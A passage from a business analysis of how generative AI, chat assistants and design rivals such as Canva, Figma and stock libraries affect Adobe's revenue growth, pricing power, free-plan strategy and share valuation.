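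Credit use exaggerates growth in the number of generations when people move from images to video, because videos use more credits. Suppose a design team makes 1,000 Firefly fills in one month, using 1,000 credits, and then 500 fills and two five-second Firefly videos the next month, using 1,500 credits. Its credit use rises by 50%, but it generates about half as many things. Adobe's customers were probably making a similar shift, because video generations grew more than eightfold over the year to early 2026. Higher credit use is still evidence of demand for expensive features, especially where customers have bought extra credits. Adobe doesn't report credit use for Firefly and partner models separately, so its totals don't show how much of the demand is for its own technology.

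The user numbers are even less specific. Adobe reached 1 billion monthly users across its products in September 2026, but most of them use Acrobat or Express, many without paying. Adobe also says that 85% of the films premiering at the 2026 Sundance festival were made with Creative Cloud tools. This suggests that film-makers haven't abandoned Adobe, but a film could count even if its editor used only one program briefly, and the figure doesn't show whether film-makers used Adobe's AI tools.

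In Adobe's latest survey of creators, 78% said creative AI had accelerated the growth of their business or following. The question covered creative AI in general, so some of the reported benefit may have come from competitors' tools. People whose businesses are growing may also have more reason to try AI.

Almost all the evidence on use and value comes from Adobe. No independent experiment appears to have measured whether Photoshop's generative tools help professionals finish real jobs faster, or whether access to them makes subscribers more likely to renew. Comparing renewal rates between people who do and don't use the tools wouldn't show whether the tools affect renewal, because subscribers with the most work probably use AI more and would have stayed anyway. Adobe could test this by giving a random group of new subscribers a larger credit allowance and comparing their cancellation rate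 after a year with that of other new subscribers.

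## Image generators and chat assistants as rivals to Adobe

Without a test like that, the results of other companies that sell pictures or design software are useful evidence of customer loyalty. Adobe's rivals in design software were still growing in late 2026, although AI has been expensive for them. Companies that sell ready-made pictures have done far worse.

### Three kinds of rival

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also make pictures. OpenAI's GPT Image models and Google's Nano Banana models can create a picture from a description or edit one that the user uploads. A user can ask the assistant to remove a litter bin from a photograph and get the edited version in the same conversation.

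These assistants reach far more people than any design program, though many of those people never make a picture. Their owners also don't need image generation to pay for itself, because it helps sell a subscription that also covers writing, research and programming. A subscriber who needs an occasional picture therefore pays nothing extra for it.

Specialist generators concentrate on one medium. Midjourney is best known for pictures, while Runway and Kling make video. In Teece's terms, these companies have an invention but few complementary assets, because they lack a general assistant's audience and the archives of working files that keep designers with Adobe. They probably need to stay visibly better than the big companies' models or build good editing tools. Adobe can also profit from their success, since a designer who uses Kling inside Firefly remains an Adobe customer.

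Design suites are more conventional rivals, since they offer templates, shared files and editing tools as well as AI. Canva and Figma are the largest of the newer ones. In video, Adobe also faces capable free programs. YMCinema's *Adobe Stock Hits Multi-Year Low* describes both AI and Blackmagic, which makes the video editor DaVinci Resolve, as threats to Adobe. It also notes that Premiere Pro and After Effects remain major tools in film and television. Blackmagic can afford to give away a version of its software because it also sells cameras and editing equipment.

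ByteDance owns CapCut, a video editor popular with people who post on social media, and also develops the Seedance video models. It can put Seedance into CapCut and pay only for the computing, while Adobe has to buy access to the model. A company that owns both the model and the editor therefore has a cost advantage over Adobe in generated video, as Google has over smaller search engines.

### AI costs at Canva and Figma

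Canva fits Christensen's description of a disruptive rival better than any chatbot does. It began as a browser tool for simple designs, used by people who didn't need most of Photoshop. *Canva's backers cut $7.1bn as the AI bill comes due* (Dina, 2026) reports that Canva's revenue reached $921.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 25.2% from a year earlier. That is about $3.7 billion a year, roughly a third of the $10.9 billion estimated for Adobe's creative applications in fiscal 2025. Canva has also expanded into office software. *Canva's productivity push is starting to gain traction* (Gordon, 2026) reports that its users have made 4.5 billion presentations and 1.4 billion documents.

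Even so, that quarter's revenue missed Canva's target, and in August the company cut its expected growth rate by a third, to 20%, its first slowdown in a decade. Melanie Perkins, its chief executive, said that demand for the AI tools Canva launched in April had "significantly exceeded" expectations. Each task cost too much for Canva to offer the tools to everyone, so it slowed the launch while it looked for savings. In November, Canva said that the roles of 1,271 staff, 22% of its workforce, would change, move or end (Wraight, 2026, *Canva affects 1,271 staff as growth slows for first time*).

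Perkins says the cost of each AI task has fallen by nearly 90% since April, while users are making three times as many designs. If the number of AI tasks also tripled, Canva's total AI bill would have fallen by about 70% (3 × 0.1 = 0.3). The bill could rise again as Canva opens the tools to more people.

Perkins blames costs, but some people may also have started making posters and invitations in ChatGPT. Canva's published figures don't distinguish between the two explanations. Growth of 25% doesn't suggest that Canva's market is collapsing. But chat assistants are a more obvious substitute for Canva than for Photoshop, so they could hurt Canva first.

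Canva, like Adobe, depends on expensive frontier models, and each extra AI design adds to its costs. Generative AI has therefore given Canva new features but no easy way to undercut Adobe on price. This complicates the usual account of disruption, in which the newcomer wins by being cheaper.

Figma makes software that teams use to design websites and apps. Adobe agreed to buy it for $20 billion in 2022, then abandoned the deal the next year after regulators objected. Figma's revenue was $391.4 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Figma (NYSE:FIG) Releases Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.32 EPS*). The number of people using its AI credits each week grew by nearly 50% at its higher-spending customers.

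Figma responded by offering more AI use at the same price, as EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices as Shares Fall 7%* (2026) reported. Figma's own model had also doubled its share of the AI work, which presumably reduced what Figma pays outside developers. Adobe, by contrast, cut the credits on new Photoshop-only plans. Giving customers more for the same money is one of the signs of commoditisation in the earlier prediction table, but growing companies also do it to build a habit among users.

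### A social post, a product photograph and a film shot

These rivals can take more work from Adobe when the result doesn't have to be exact. Suppose a café wants to announce on social media that it now opens on Sundays. An assistant can write the announcement, make a picture of coffee and cake, and put the words on it. The owner can check the result in a few seconds. A slightly odd-looking cake hardly matters, because few people will look at the post for long.

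The café doesn't need Adobe for this job. If it posts every day and wants the same logo, colours and lettering each time, a template is more convenient because the café can change the date without altering anything else. That is a reason to use a design suite, but not Adobe's in particular, since Canva offers templates too.

Product photographs are harder for a chat assistant to edit. Suppose a shoe company wants to remove a scratch from a photograph, put the shoe on a plain background and match the sole to the brand's exact shade of red. An assistant can do most of this from a short request. But a generative model draws new pixels, so it may change the stitching or a letter on the label while removing the scratch. The customer would then see a slightly different shoe from the one in the box. In Photoshop, the designer can limit the change to the scratch and enter the exact color values for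 the red.

Errors of this kind take a long time to find in large batches. If an assistant gets 95% of 500 product pictures right, someone still has to compare all 500 with the originals to find the 25 that are wrong. At a minute each, that takes more than eight hours. This supports the prediction by Catalini and colleagues that checking will stay valuable as production gets cheaper.

Another example of an exact edit, from *Adobe*, an investor's newsletter (Bear, 2026), is changing the shadow on only the lower third of the left side of a man's face. Bear estimates that this takes twenty attempts in a chat window and forty-five seconds in Photoshop. These numbers are illustrative, not test results, but the reasoning is sound because pointing to a place in a picture is much quicker than describing it. An assistant would lose this disadvantage if it let people select and brush precisely, and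 it would be an even closer substitute for Photoshop if it also kept each object on its own layer.

To make an actor filmed in a studio appear on the deck of a burning ship, an effects artist separates the actor from the studio background in every frame, matches the new background to the camera's movement, adds fire and smoke as separate layers, and adjusts the light. At 24 frames a second, a five-second shot has 120 frames, and viewers may notice if the edge of the actor's hair flickers in even a few of them.

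A video generator can produce a burning ship in minutes. At Adobe's credit prices, 50 five-second attempts with Google's Veo 3.1 would cost about $62, which is trivial for a film. But if the director likes the fire and only wants it to start six frames later, generating a new clip may change both the fire and the actor's performance. In After Effects, the artist can move the fire layer along the timeline without affecting the actor.

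Generators are therefore more useful to the effects artist as a source of fire, smoke and backgrounds than as a replacement for the program that combines them. But Adobe already has competitors for this kind of work. Studios also use specialised programs such as Nuke, and DaVinci Resolve has its own tools for combining layers of video.

Assistants are strongest at simple jobs, such as making an occasional social post. Adobe probably earns least per user from these jobs, because the people who do them are likely to use Express or a free plan. Adobe's immediate loss is therefore small, but assistants can improve on easy jobs before they compete for difficult ones, which is how Christensen expected a leader to lose its market.

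### The decline of stock pictures

Stock pictures are ready-made photographs and illustrations that customers license instead of commissioning their own. They are easy to replace with generative AI, because a company that wants a picture of people smiling around a laptop doesn't care who the people are. It can describe the scene to an image model and get a picture that fits its layout better than anything in a stock library.

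Adobe's Stock business was shrinking faster than planned by March 2026. Stock brings in about $450 million a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Adobe’s Own AI Tool Is Destroying Its Own Stock Photo Business* (2026), which is 1.7% of Adobe's ARR at the time. Losing all of it over two years would reduce Adobe's growth by less than a percentage point a year. Without Stock, ARR would have grown by 11.2% in the first fiscal quarter instead of 10.9%. MBI Deep Dives' *Editing Adobe* points out that growth would still have slowed, so Stock can't be the whole explanation.

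Adobe said that customers were choosing between stock pictures and generative AI, but it did not say how many chose Firefly. 24/7 Wall St. concludes that Firefly is taking customers from Adobe Stock, which would be a fairly manageable problem because Adobe would lose a sale in one product and gain one in another. But some customers have probably gone to ChatGPT, Gemini or Midjourney instead.

Shutterstock, which runs one of the largest stock libraries, gives a clearer picture because it publishes its revenue and downloads every quarter. The percentages compare each quarter with the same one in 2025:

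| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue from content | Change | Paid downloads | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $178.1 million | −12% | 104.1 million | −14% |
| Second | $165.7 million | −17% | 98.7 million | −12% |
| Third | $158.1 million | −19% | 90.9 million | −19% |

Shutterstock's subscribers fell from 1,060,000 to 890,000 over the year to September 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026). In the second quarter, the number of subscribers fell by 11% but revenue from them fell by less than 8%, so revenue per subscriber rose by about 4%. As in the invented example near the beginning, higher revenue per customer hid part of the loss of customers.

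The 33% fall in Shutterstock's total revenue in the third quarter overstates the damage to stock pictures. More than half of the fall came from a separate category, "Data, Distribution, and Services", which includes licensing pictures to train AI models. Revenue in that category fell by 76%. It varies a lot with the timing of deliveries, but it was also down by nearly half over the first nine months of the year. Selling training data has therefore not made up for the revenue Shutterstock is losing on downloads.

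Shutterstock attributed the decline in the first quarter mainly to "weakness in new customer acquisition" (Shutterstock, 2026) and gave the same reason for the second (Shutterstock, 2026), without naming AI as the cause. New customers are the most likely to try an image generator first, because they have no subscription to use up. But Shutterstock also spent 16% less on sales and marketing in the second quarter than a year earlier, which could have reduced sign-ups by itself. It was also waiting for a merger that never happened, and it paid $35 million to settle an American government investigation into how it enrolled subscribers and let them cancel. AI probably explains much of the decline, but these figures can't show how much.

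Getty Images, the other big stock company, filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 with a rescue plan already agreed, as Law360's *Getty Images Files Ch. 11 Case With More Than $1B Of Debt* reported. Slashdot's *Getty Images Files For US Bankruptcy, Advances Restructuring Plan* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that mentions heavy debt and competition from AI-generated pictures. Stout argues in *Getty Images Chapter 11* that debt and legal costs did most of the harm, while AI eroded the cheap end of the business.

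Getty's accounts support Stout. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue fell only 2.5%, and by its own adjusted measure it had $48.4 million left after running costs and capital spending. Interest could absorb all of that money, since Stout puts Getty's net interest costs over the latest twelve months at $198 million, or about $49.5 million a quarter.

Some of the interest was on money Getty had borrowed to buy Shutterstock. Getty repaid that money in July, when it abandoned the $3.7 billion merger over a condition set by Britain's competition regulator (Ray, 2026, *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*). It also paid $110.9 million that quarter after losing a lawsuit over rights to buy its shares. Under the rescue plan, the Getty family and an investment firm will put in up to $533 million, and bondholders will give up $270 million of debt, according to Getty Images'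 *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment* (2026).

The difference in revenue between Getty's two main kinds of picture is better evidence of AI's effect than the company's bankruptcy. Getty Images (2026) reported that second-quarter revenue fell by 2.6% for creative pictures, the kind used in advertisements and brochures, and rose by 9.2% for editorial pictures, which show real events. The same indebted company sells both, so debt doesn't easily explain the difference. A newspaper that wants a picture of last night's match needs one taken at the match, which an image model can't supply. The football World Cup, which began in June, probably also increased editorial revenue.

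Getty's creative revenue also held up much better than Shutterstock's content revenue, which fell by 17% in the same quarter. Getty said its business remained strong among large companies but was weak among agencies and at iStock, its cheaper brand. This fits the earlier prediction, based on Costa's argument, that small customers with simple needs would switch to AI first. Getty's annual subscribers fell by 25% to 240,000 over the year while its subscription revenue rose by 7%, according to Subscription Insider's *Getty Images Subscription Revenue Rises as Subscribers Fall* (2026). However, Getty had chosen to leave part of that business.

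Image generators can replace stock libraries and also give people more reason to use Photoshop. Stock libraries sell finished pictures, which image generators also produce. Photoshop is a tool for editing pictures, and generated pictures often need editing. The effect of image generators on stock libraries is therefore a poor guide to their effect on Photoshop.

### More design, or fewer designers?

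If AI reduced the number of designers, Adobe would have fewer subscriptions to sell. Bear argues that the number won't fall, because cheaper tools have usually brought more people into a field.

Bear relies on historical examples. In 1979 the first electronic spreadsheet, VisiCalc, did in moments what took accountants days, yet America had far more accountants four decades later. In 1985 PageMaker let people lay out pages on an ordinary computer, and the number of American graphic designers rose from about 133,000 in 1982 to 265,900 in 2024. Bear compares this with economist William Stanley Jevons's observation that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's coal use because they made steam power worth using for more purposes.

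Whether this happens with design depends on how much more of it companies order when it gets cheaper. Suppose AI doubles what each designer can produce and halves the cost of each design. A company that used to employ 100 designers would then need:

| Designs ordered, compared with before | Designers needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as many | 75 |
| 2 times as many | 100 |
| 3 times as many | 150 |

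If orders rose 50%, design would seem to be booming, but Adobe would still lose a quarter of its seats at this company. Bear's argument holds only if orders more than double. A threefold increase is easy to imagine for online advertising, where a company can test fifty versions of a picture instead of three, but much harder for packaging or annual reports, since a company doesn't need three times as many reports.

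For Adobe to benefit, the extra work also has to go to people who use its software. If a marketing manager makes forty of those fifty versions in ChatGPT, the manager's company produces far more design without buying another Adobe subscription.

Bear's employment figures are weaker evidence than they look. The number of graphic designers grew by about 1.7% a year. Total American employment grew by about 60% over the same period, so design grew faster than average, but not dramatically. The two counts may also use different definitions of a designer, and Bear's figures for accountants include clerks in 1980 and auditors in 2022. The designer figures end in 2024, when image generators were still new, so they mostly reflect the effects of desktop publishing and the web.

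Bear mainly discusses occupations that grew, but PageMaker's history also includes typesetters, who lost their work to designers with computers even as page layout flourished. The International Typographical Union lost half its members between 1984 and 1987. Photo retouchers and illustrators who supply stock libraries could be in the typesetters' position now, even if the total number of people doing creative work rises.

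Even where an occupation grew, the dominant software often lost its lead. VisiCalc lost its market to Lotus 1-2-3 within a few years, and PageMaker lost much of professional publishing to QuarkXPress. Bear's history therefore gives more reason for optimism about demand for design than about Adobe's share of it.

### People who never open Photoshop

Bear also sets out the pessimistic case before arguing against it. Hundreds of millions of people now use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini every day for writing and planning. They ask for pictures there too, because the assistant is already open, without comparing it with Photoshop or deciding against Adobe. As today's professionals retire, their replacements may have grown up using assistants, and casual users would stop becoming paying professionals. Bear imagines growth in Adobe's annual recurring revenue falling from 11% to 8% and then 6% over about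 a decade, with a plausible excuse for each drop.

This kind of decline would be hard to see in Adobe's results. Suppose a company has 100 subscribers. Each year 8% of existing subscribers leave and 14 new ones join, so after ten years it has about 142. If only 7 join each year, it has about 93, a third fewer, even though the share of subscribers who leave each year hasn't changed. If the company also raised its prices by 3% a year, its revenue would still be about 25% higher after ten years than at the start.

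Retention rates are therefore a poor measure of this problem. The number of new paying subscribers, especially young ones, would be much more useful, but Adobe doesn't publish it. Its free creative applications are gaining users quickly, so newcomers are still finding Adobe. It is less clear that they are learning the skills that would later make them reluctant to leave, since a free phone app has little in common with the full version of Photoshop.

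The usual reply to the habit argument is that professionals need precise control, as the product photograph and the film shot illustrate. This explains well why today's professionals stay with Adobe, but the habit argument is about the people who will replace them. The reply holds for those people only if they start with an assistant, run into its limits, and then choose Adobe's software to get past them.

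Some beginners who make all their pictures in ChatGPT will surely still learn Photoshop, because they may need it to get a first job. Design courses teach it partly because employers ask for it, and employers ask for it partly because their clients and colleagues exchange Photoshop files. This could continue for many years, since no single employer gains much by abandoning a format that everyone else uses.

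Adobe's position would weaken if an assistant offered precise selection and editable layers inside the chat, which is the second stage of Bear's pessimistic case. Beginners could then learn to do exact work in the program they already used every day. Employers would start to receive good applications from people who had never needed Photoshop, and would have less reason to require it.

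## Adobe's subscription revenue and its move to free plans

A change in beginners' habits would take years to reach Adobe's accounts, and it is not yet visible in its revenue. *Adobe revenue rises 13% as its AI subscription business expands* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on 28 August, rose by 13% to $6.76 billion, or by 12% without currency effects. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) reached $27.5 billion. These are the latest figures, as fourth-quarter results are due on 9 December, according to SmartArena's *Výsledky Adobe za štvrtý štvrťrok a fiškálny rok 2026* ("Adobe's results for the fourth quarter and fiscal year 2026").

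ARR growth looks weaker after subtracting a company that Adobe bought during the year.

### Growth without Semrush

In April 2026 Adobe completed its purchase of Semrush, whose software helps companies appear in search results and AI assistants' answers. The purchase immediately added about $480 million to Adobe's annual recurring revenue (ARR), none of which reflects demand for Photoshop or Firefly.

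At the end of the second quarter, ARR was $27.10 billion, up 12.5% from a year earlier, which implies a year-earlier figure of about $24.09 billion (27.10 / 1.125). Without Semrush, ARR would have been $26.62 billion, and growth would have been 10.5% (26.62 / 24.09 = 1.105).

The same method works for the third quarter, when ARR grew by 11.2%, according to StockStory's *ADBE Q3 Deep Dive* (2026). The last figure in the table assumes that Semrush's ARR was still $480 million in August. If it had grown by then, the rest of Adobe did slightly worse than that figure shows.

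| Fiscal quarter | Revenue | ARR growth on a year earlier | ARR growth without Semrush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | $6.40 billion | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Q2 2026 | $6.62 billion | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| Q3 2026 | $6.76 billion | 11.2% | 9.3% |

ARR had grown by 11.5% in fiscal 2025, so underlying growth has slowed by about two percentage points in three quarters.

The purchase also hid a cut in Adobe's target for the full year. In December 2025, while the deal was still pending, Adobe aimed for ARR growth of "over 10%" in fiscal 2026. The target in its June results was 10.2% (Adobe (2026)), which sounds like the same goal but now included Semrush. The calculation starts from ARR of $25.66 billion at the beginning of the year:

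25.66 × 1.102 = 28.28

28.28 − 0.48 = 27.80

27.80 / 25.66 = 1.083

The new target therefore required the business Adobe already owned to grow by only about 8.3%. That would add $2.14 billion, compared with $2.57 billion at 10% growth, so Adobe had lowered its expectations by at least $430 million. VectorShift's summary of the June results call includes an analyst's estimate of roughly $500 million.

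Adobe still had to add about $780 million of ARR in the fourth quarter to reach the June target, after adding $400 million in the third. An increase that large is more plausible than it sounds because many large companies sign contracts near the end of the year.

Semrush affects revenue less, contributing about $40 million in the second quarter. Without it, Adobe's revenue would have grown by 12.0% instead of 12.7%. But Semrush accounts for about half of the increase in Adobe's full-year revenue target that June. The target's midpoint rose by $550 million, based on the old and new ranges in Futurum's *Adobe Q2 FY 2026*, and Adobe expected about $280 million from Semrush.

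### How much of the growth comes from AI?

Adobe's annualized recurring revenue (ARR) from products built around AI, which it calls AI-first ARR, passed $500 million in the second quarter, three times as much as a year earlier. That was about 2% of Adobe's total ARR of $27.1 billion. By the end of August, AI-first ARR had passed $650 million, or 2.4% of the total.

Annualized recurring revenue (ARR) from Adobe's AI-first products was more than 150% higher in August than a year earlier, an increase of about $390 million. Adobe's total ARR, excluding Semrush, rose by about $2.3 billion over the same period. If the AI-first figure also excludes Semrush, AI-first products account for about a sixth of that increase.

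Besides creative tools, the AI-first figure includes Acrobat AI Assistant, which answers questions about documents, and AI products for marketing departments. In June, Adobe put Firefly's ARR at close to $300 million, including the Firefly application, extra credits and services for large companies. Firefly was still about a third smaller than the shrinking Adobe Stock business, but ARR from the application and extra credits rose by about 50% in the second quarter and 40% in the third.

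In September 2025, Adobe also reported more than $5 billion of "AI-influenced" ARR, when its AI-first ARR had only just passed $250 million (Adobe, 2025). The AI-influenced figure was about a fifth of Adobe's total ARR, but it is weak evidence of what AI has caused.

A designer who has paid $60 a month for Creative Cloud since 2018 might now use Generative Fill twice a week. AI has influenced her subscription in some sense, but if she would have kept paying without it, counting her full $720 a year as a result of AI would be wrong. If she would instead have left for a rival that offered AI, all $720 depends on Adobe's AI features, but the AI-first figure would include none of it.

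AI-first ARR can therefore understate the value of AI to Adobe, because it leaves out subscriptions that AI features have saved. It can also overstate that value, since someone may buy a Firefly plan instead of another Adobe product. Nordqvist similarly argues that because Adobe chose which products the figure covers, it can't show how much AI contributed to the growth of established subscriptions.

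### Profit is growing more slowly than revenue

Adobe's profits give some idea of what it costs to keep revenue growing. In the second quarter of fiscal 2026, revenue rose by 13% but operating profit rose by only 6%. Part of the gap came from a $70 million write-down in an older publishing and advertising business and a $30 million charge for possible losses. Without those two items, operating profit would have risen by about 11%.

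Adobe's sales and marketing costs rose by 16%, which took them from 27.7 to 28.5 cents per dollar of revenue. The cost of providing subscriptions, which presumably includes much of the computing for AI features, went from 9.0 to 9.1 cents per dollar of subscription revenue. So far, Adobe seems to be spending more to attract customers without a noticeable rise in the cost of serving them relative to revenue. Canva's experience shows that this cost could rise if free users start making far more pictures.

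Adobe's results look better when measured by earnings per share than by net profit. Net profit rose by just 1% in the second quarter, but earnings per share rose by 8% because Adobe had bought back some of its shares. In the third quarter, net profit rose by about 3% and earnings per share by more than 10%. Buybacks benefit the remaining shareholders but don't make Photoshop harder to replace.

### The June decision

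Until mid-2026, Adobe directed most new visitors to its website towards a paid plan. On 11 June it said that it would send more of them to free versions of Firefly, Express and Acrobat and ask for payment later. It also postponed changes to Creative Cloud's prices and plans intended for the second half of the fiscal year. Adobe told analysts that it had not cancelled the price changes, according to the summary in Statementdog's *Adobe Inc (ADBE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* ("2026 Q2 earnings call transcript").

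Adobe warned that both decisions would reduce ARR growth from individual subscribers for the rest of the year. In March, it had already told investors that rapid growth in users of its newer products "dampens ARR in the short term".

David Wadhwani, who then ran Adobe's creative business, said more newcomers were arriving from chatbots or after searching for help with a particular task, and they wanted to finish the task before deciding whether to pay. Someone who needs to remove the background from one photograph may well go to ChatGPT if Adobe shows her prices first. Visits to Adobe's website had grown by more than 40% in a year, so it could lose many such people.

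The free creative plans were already growing quickly. Their monthly users rose from more than 50 million to more than 90 million in the year to May 2026, and passed 100 million by the end of August. These figures cover the web and mobile versions of Firefly, Express, Premiere, Photoshop and Lightroom. Adobe also reports more than 850 million users for Acrobat and Express together, but both totals include Express, so adding them would count some people twice.

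There is little sign yet that the June decision has sped up this growth. Adobe's rounded totals for the last four quarters are 70, 80, 90 and 100 million. However, each figure is a minimum, so the totals could hide a modest change in growth, and the last quarter included only about eleven weeks under the new policy.

### How many free users have to pay?

Adobe doesn't publish the share of free users who become subscribers. A hypothetical example shows how large that share would have to be for the new policy to pay off.

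Suppose that 2% of visitors buy a subscription when Adobe sends them straight to a paid plan, and that each buyer is worth $600 in profit before they eventually leave. Each visitor is then worth $12 on average (0.02 × 600). With a free plan, Adobe spends $1 per visitor on computing and support, and those who later subscribe are worth 90% as much, or $540. If a share c of visitors eventually pays, Adobe breaks even when:

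540c − 1 = 12

This gives c = 13/540, or about 2.4%. Adobe would need to turn a fifth more visitors into subscribers than before. The table shows the necessary share under other assumptions:

| Cost of the free plan per visitor | Each sale worth 90% as much | 70% as much | 50% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 2.3% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| $1 | 2.4% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| $3 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

In this example, the value of each sale matters more than the cost of the free plan. If people who would have bought Creative Cloud buy a cheap Firefly plan instead, Adobe needs roughly twice as many buyers. Cheaper AI models would help only a little.

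A free plan could also attract people who would never have visited a pricing page. If it brought in 25% more visitors, Adobe would break even with only 2.0% of visitors paying, almost the same share as before. But existing subscribers may find that the free version is enough. Losing one who would have brought in another $600 of profit cancels out slightly more than one new customer worth $540.

The example also explains why a free plan slows ARR growth at first. If a million visitors see a paid plan, 20,000 subscribe immediately and Adobe adds their payments to ARR. If they start on a free plan instead, 24,000 may eventually subscribe, but they add nothing to ARR until then. Lower ARR growth this year is therefore to be expected whether the plan succeeds or fails.

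### Investment or lost pricing power?

Adobe presents its move to free plans as an investment, saying that its audience is larger than ever and that this is the time to win the next generation of users. Free plans are also the obvious response to the risk that beginners will make all their pictures in a chat assistant and never try Adobe's software.

Adobe's model for its free plans is Acrobat Reader. The free program made PDFs readable almost everywhere, which gave people a reason to pay for Acrobat to create and edit them. The comparison is only partly convincing. An extra Reader user cost Adobe almost nothing, while free Firefly users add to its computing costs. Each new Reader user also gave other people another reason to make PDFs, whereas someone who makes a birthday card in Firefly doesn't make Photoshop more useful to anyone else.

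The less favourable interpretation is that Adobe can no longer raise prices as easily as it used to. The earlier prediction table lists both giving more away and delaying price rises as signs of commoditisation. *Adobe Freemium AI Strategy* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that investors feared Adobe would attract free users faster than it could persuade them to pay. Those doubts persisted even though the June results had beaten analysts' forecasts for revenue, earnings and ARR (Garg, *Adobe postQ*, 2026).

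Price rises had mattered to Adobe's growth. Its Digital Media division, which then contained the creative applications and Acrobat, added about $2 billion of ARR in fiscal 2025. Adobe said that more than 75% of this came from new subscriptions and from selling customers additional or more expensive products. The rest, up to $500 million, came from price rises. Adobe's June cut to its ARR expectations was about the same size. That may be a coincidence, since the cut also included sales lost to free plans, but postponing price rises could account for a large part of the slowdown.

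There was a practical argument for postponing the price rise, so the delay doesn't prove that customers would have refused it. Raising the price of Creative Cloud just as Adobe begins promoting free alternatives would give existing subscribers a reason to look at those alternatives. Adobe also said that Creative Cloud's growth in the second quarter came from Creative Cloud Pro, the more expensive bundle. Customers who strongly objected to Adobe's prices would be unlikely to choose it.

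The evidence so far partly supports both interpretations. Adobe expected the lost ARR growth to come from individuals. It reported strong retention among large companies and more than 20% growth in the number of customers with over $10 million of ARR. Adobe seems to have kept its pricing power with companies but become less sure of it with individuals, who have the most free alternatives.

Adobe told investors in September that it would resume price changes selectively. If it can do so without losing many individual subscribers, the delay will look voluntary. But it will be much harder to dismiss the explanation that Adobe has lost pricing power if it exempts individuals from the changes year after year.

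Most of the people now responsible for the plan did not announce it. The finance chief left four days after the announcement, and Wadhwani was due to step down on 27 September, according to KSL's *Adobe beats third-quarter revenue estimates on AI product demand*. Anil Chakravarthy, the new chief executive, has endorsed the approach, saying that Adobe should "prove value first" and then find the best point to ask new users for money. He can move that point at any time, and a stricter limit on free use would probably raise ARR for a few quarters, even if it drove away people who might have subscribed later.

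### Staying by choice or because leaving is expensive

Even reliable retention figures would not show whether Adobe's customers like its products. Some stay because they prefer Photoshop, some because their files and colleagues depend on it, and some because Adobe would charge them for leaving early.

The US government sued Adobe in June 2024, alleging that the company had hidden the early termination fee on its "annual, paid monthly" plan and made cancelling unnecessarily difficult. Adobe disputed the allegations. The plan looks like a monthly subscription, but the customer commits to a year, and someone who cancelled during the first year could owe half of the remaining payments.

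Suppose a student takes out such a plan at $60 a month and wants to leave after four months. She has eight payments left, totaling $480, so the fee is half of that, or $240. Staying would cost her $240 more than leaving and give her eight more months of the software. She should stay if the software is worth at least $30 a month to her, half of what she pays. Adobe would then count her as a retained customer for the rest of the year, even though she would not buy the plan again at that price.

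A fee like this can't explain why a professional designer keeps paying after the first year. She must have another reason, such as her archive of layered files or a preference for the software. The fee has most effect on new and occasional users, who have little else keeping them and the widest choice of free image tools. These customers are also the most likely to show early signs of commoditisation, and the fee can delay their departure by several months.

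Adobe's cancellation fees have also led to an inquiry in Britain. Rules that made it free to leave would probably increase cancellations at first, because people waiting for their year to end could leave at once. A brief increase would mean that the fee had mainly delayed departures. If cancellations stayed high, the fee had probably also been keeping people who would otherwise have left over time, and fewer individuals had stayed by preference than Adobe's subscriber numbers suggested.

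The free plans may make retention easier to interpret. Someone who has used Firefly for three months before paying knows what she is buying, and is less likely to regret it than someone who bought a year's subscription to fix one photograph. Adobe says that free Firefly users who start paying are highly engaged and use a lot of credits. This is an early impression of a small group, probably the keenest users. But their renewals will be better evidence of preference than renewals by customers who would have had to pay a fee to leave.

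## What share prices say about expected durability

Evidence from those renewals will take years to gather, but investors have to value Adobe's and Alphabet's future profits now. Share prices therefore contain a forecast of durability. In late 2026 they implied a much better future for Alphabet than for Adobe, even though Alphabet's shares had just lost an eighth of their value in a day.

### From a price to a number of years

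A share is a claim on a company's future profits. The later investors expect a dollar of profit, the less they will pay for it today, because they could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime and the dollar may never arrive. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $1 due in one year is worth 91 cents today, and $1 due in two years is worth 83 cents.

Suppose a company will earn the same amount every year for T years and then nothing. If r is the discount rate, adding up the discounted profits gives:

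price / earnings = (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r

The left side is the price-earnings ratio, the price of a share divided by a year's earnings per share. If the ratio is 8 and r is 10%, then 1.1^−T must equal 0.2, so T is about 17 years. The table shows how many years of flat earnings other ratios imply:

| Price-earnings ratio | r = 8% | r = 10% | r = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 years | 10 years | 11 years |
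| 8 | 13 years | 17 years | 28 years |
| 9 | 17 years | 24 years | Impossible |
| 10 | 21 years | For ever | Impossible |
| 12 | 42 years | Impossible | Impossible |

Flat earnings can't justify a price-earnings ratio above 1/r, where r is the discount rate, however long they last. At a 10% discount rate, that limit is 10. A higher ratio implies growth. If earnings grow at a rate g for ever, the ratio is 1 / (r − g), so a ratio of 20 at a 10% discount rate implies growth of 5% a year.

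### Which earnings?

The results use a share price of $252.23 for Adobe, from InTickers' *Adobe Inc. (ADBE) Stock Analysis* of 15 September 2026, and $283.82 for Alphabet, its closing price on 29 October. The last column uses a 10% discount rate.

| Earnings used | Earnings per share | Ratio | What the price implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe, last four quarters, GAAP | $17.92 | 14.1 | 2.9% growth for ever |
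| Adobe, fiscal 2026 target, non-GAAP | $24.48 | 10.3 | 0.3% growth for ever |
| Alphabet, latest quarter × 4 | $8.48 | 33.5 | 7.0% growth for ever |
| Alphabet, latest quarter × 4, without investment losses | $10.68 | 26.6 | 6.2% growth for ever |

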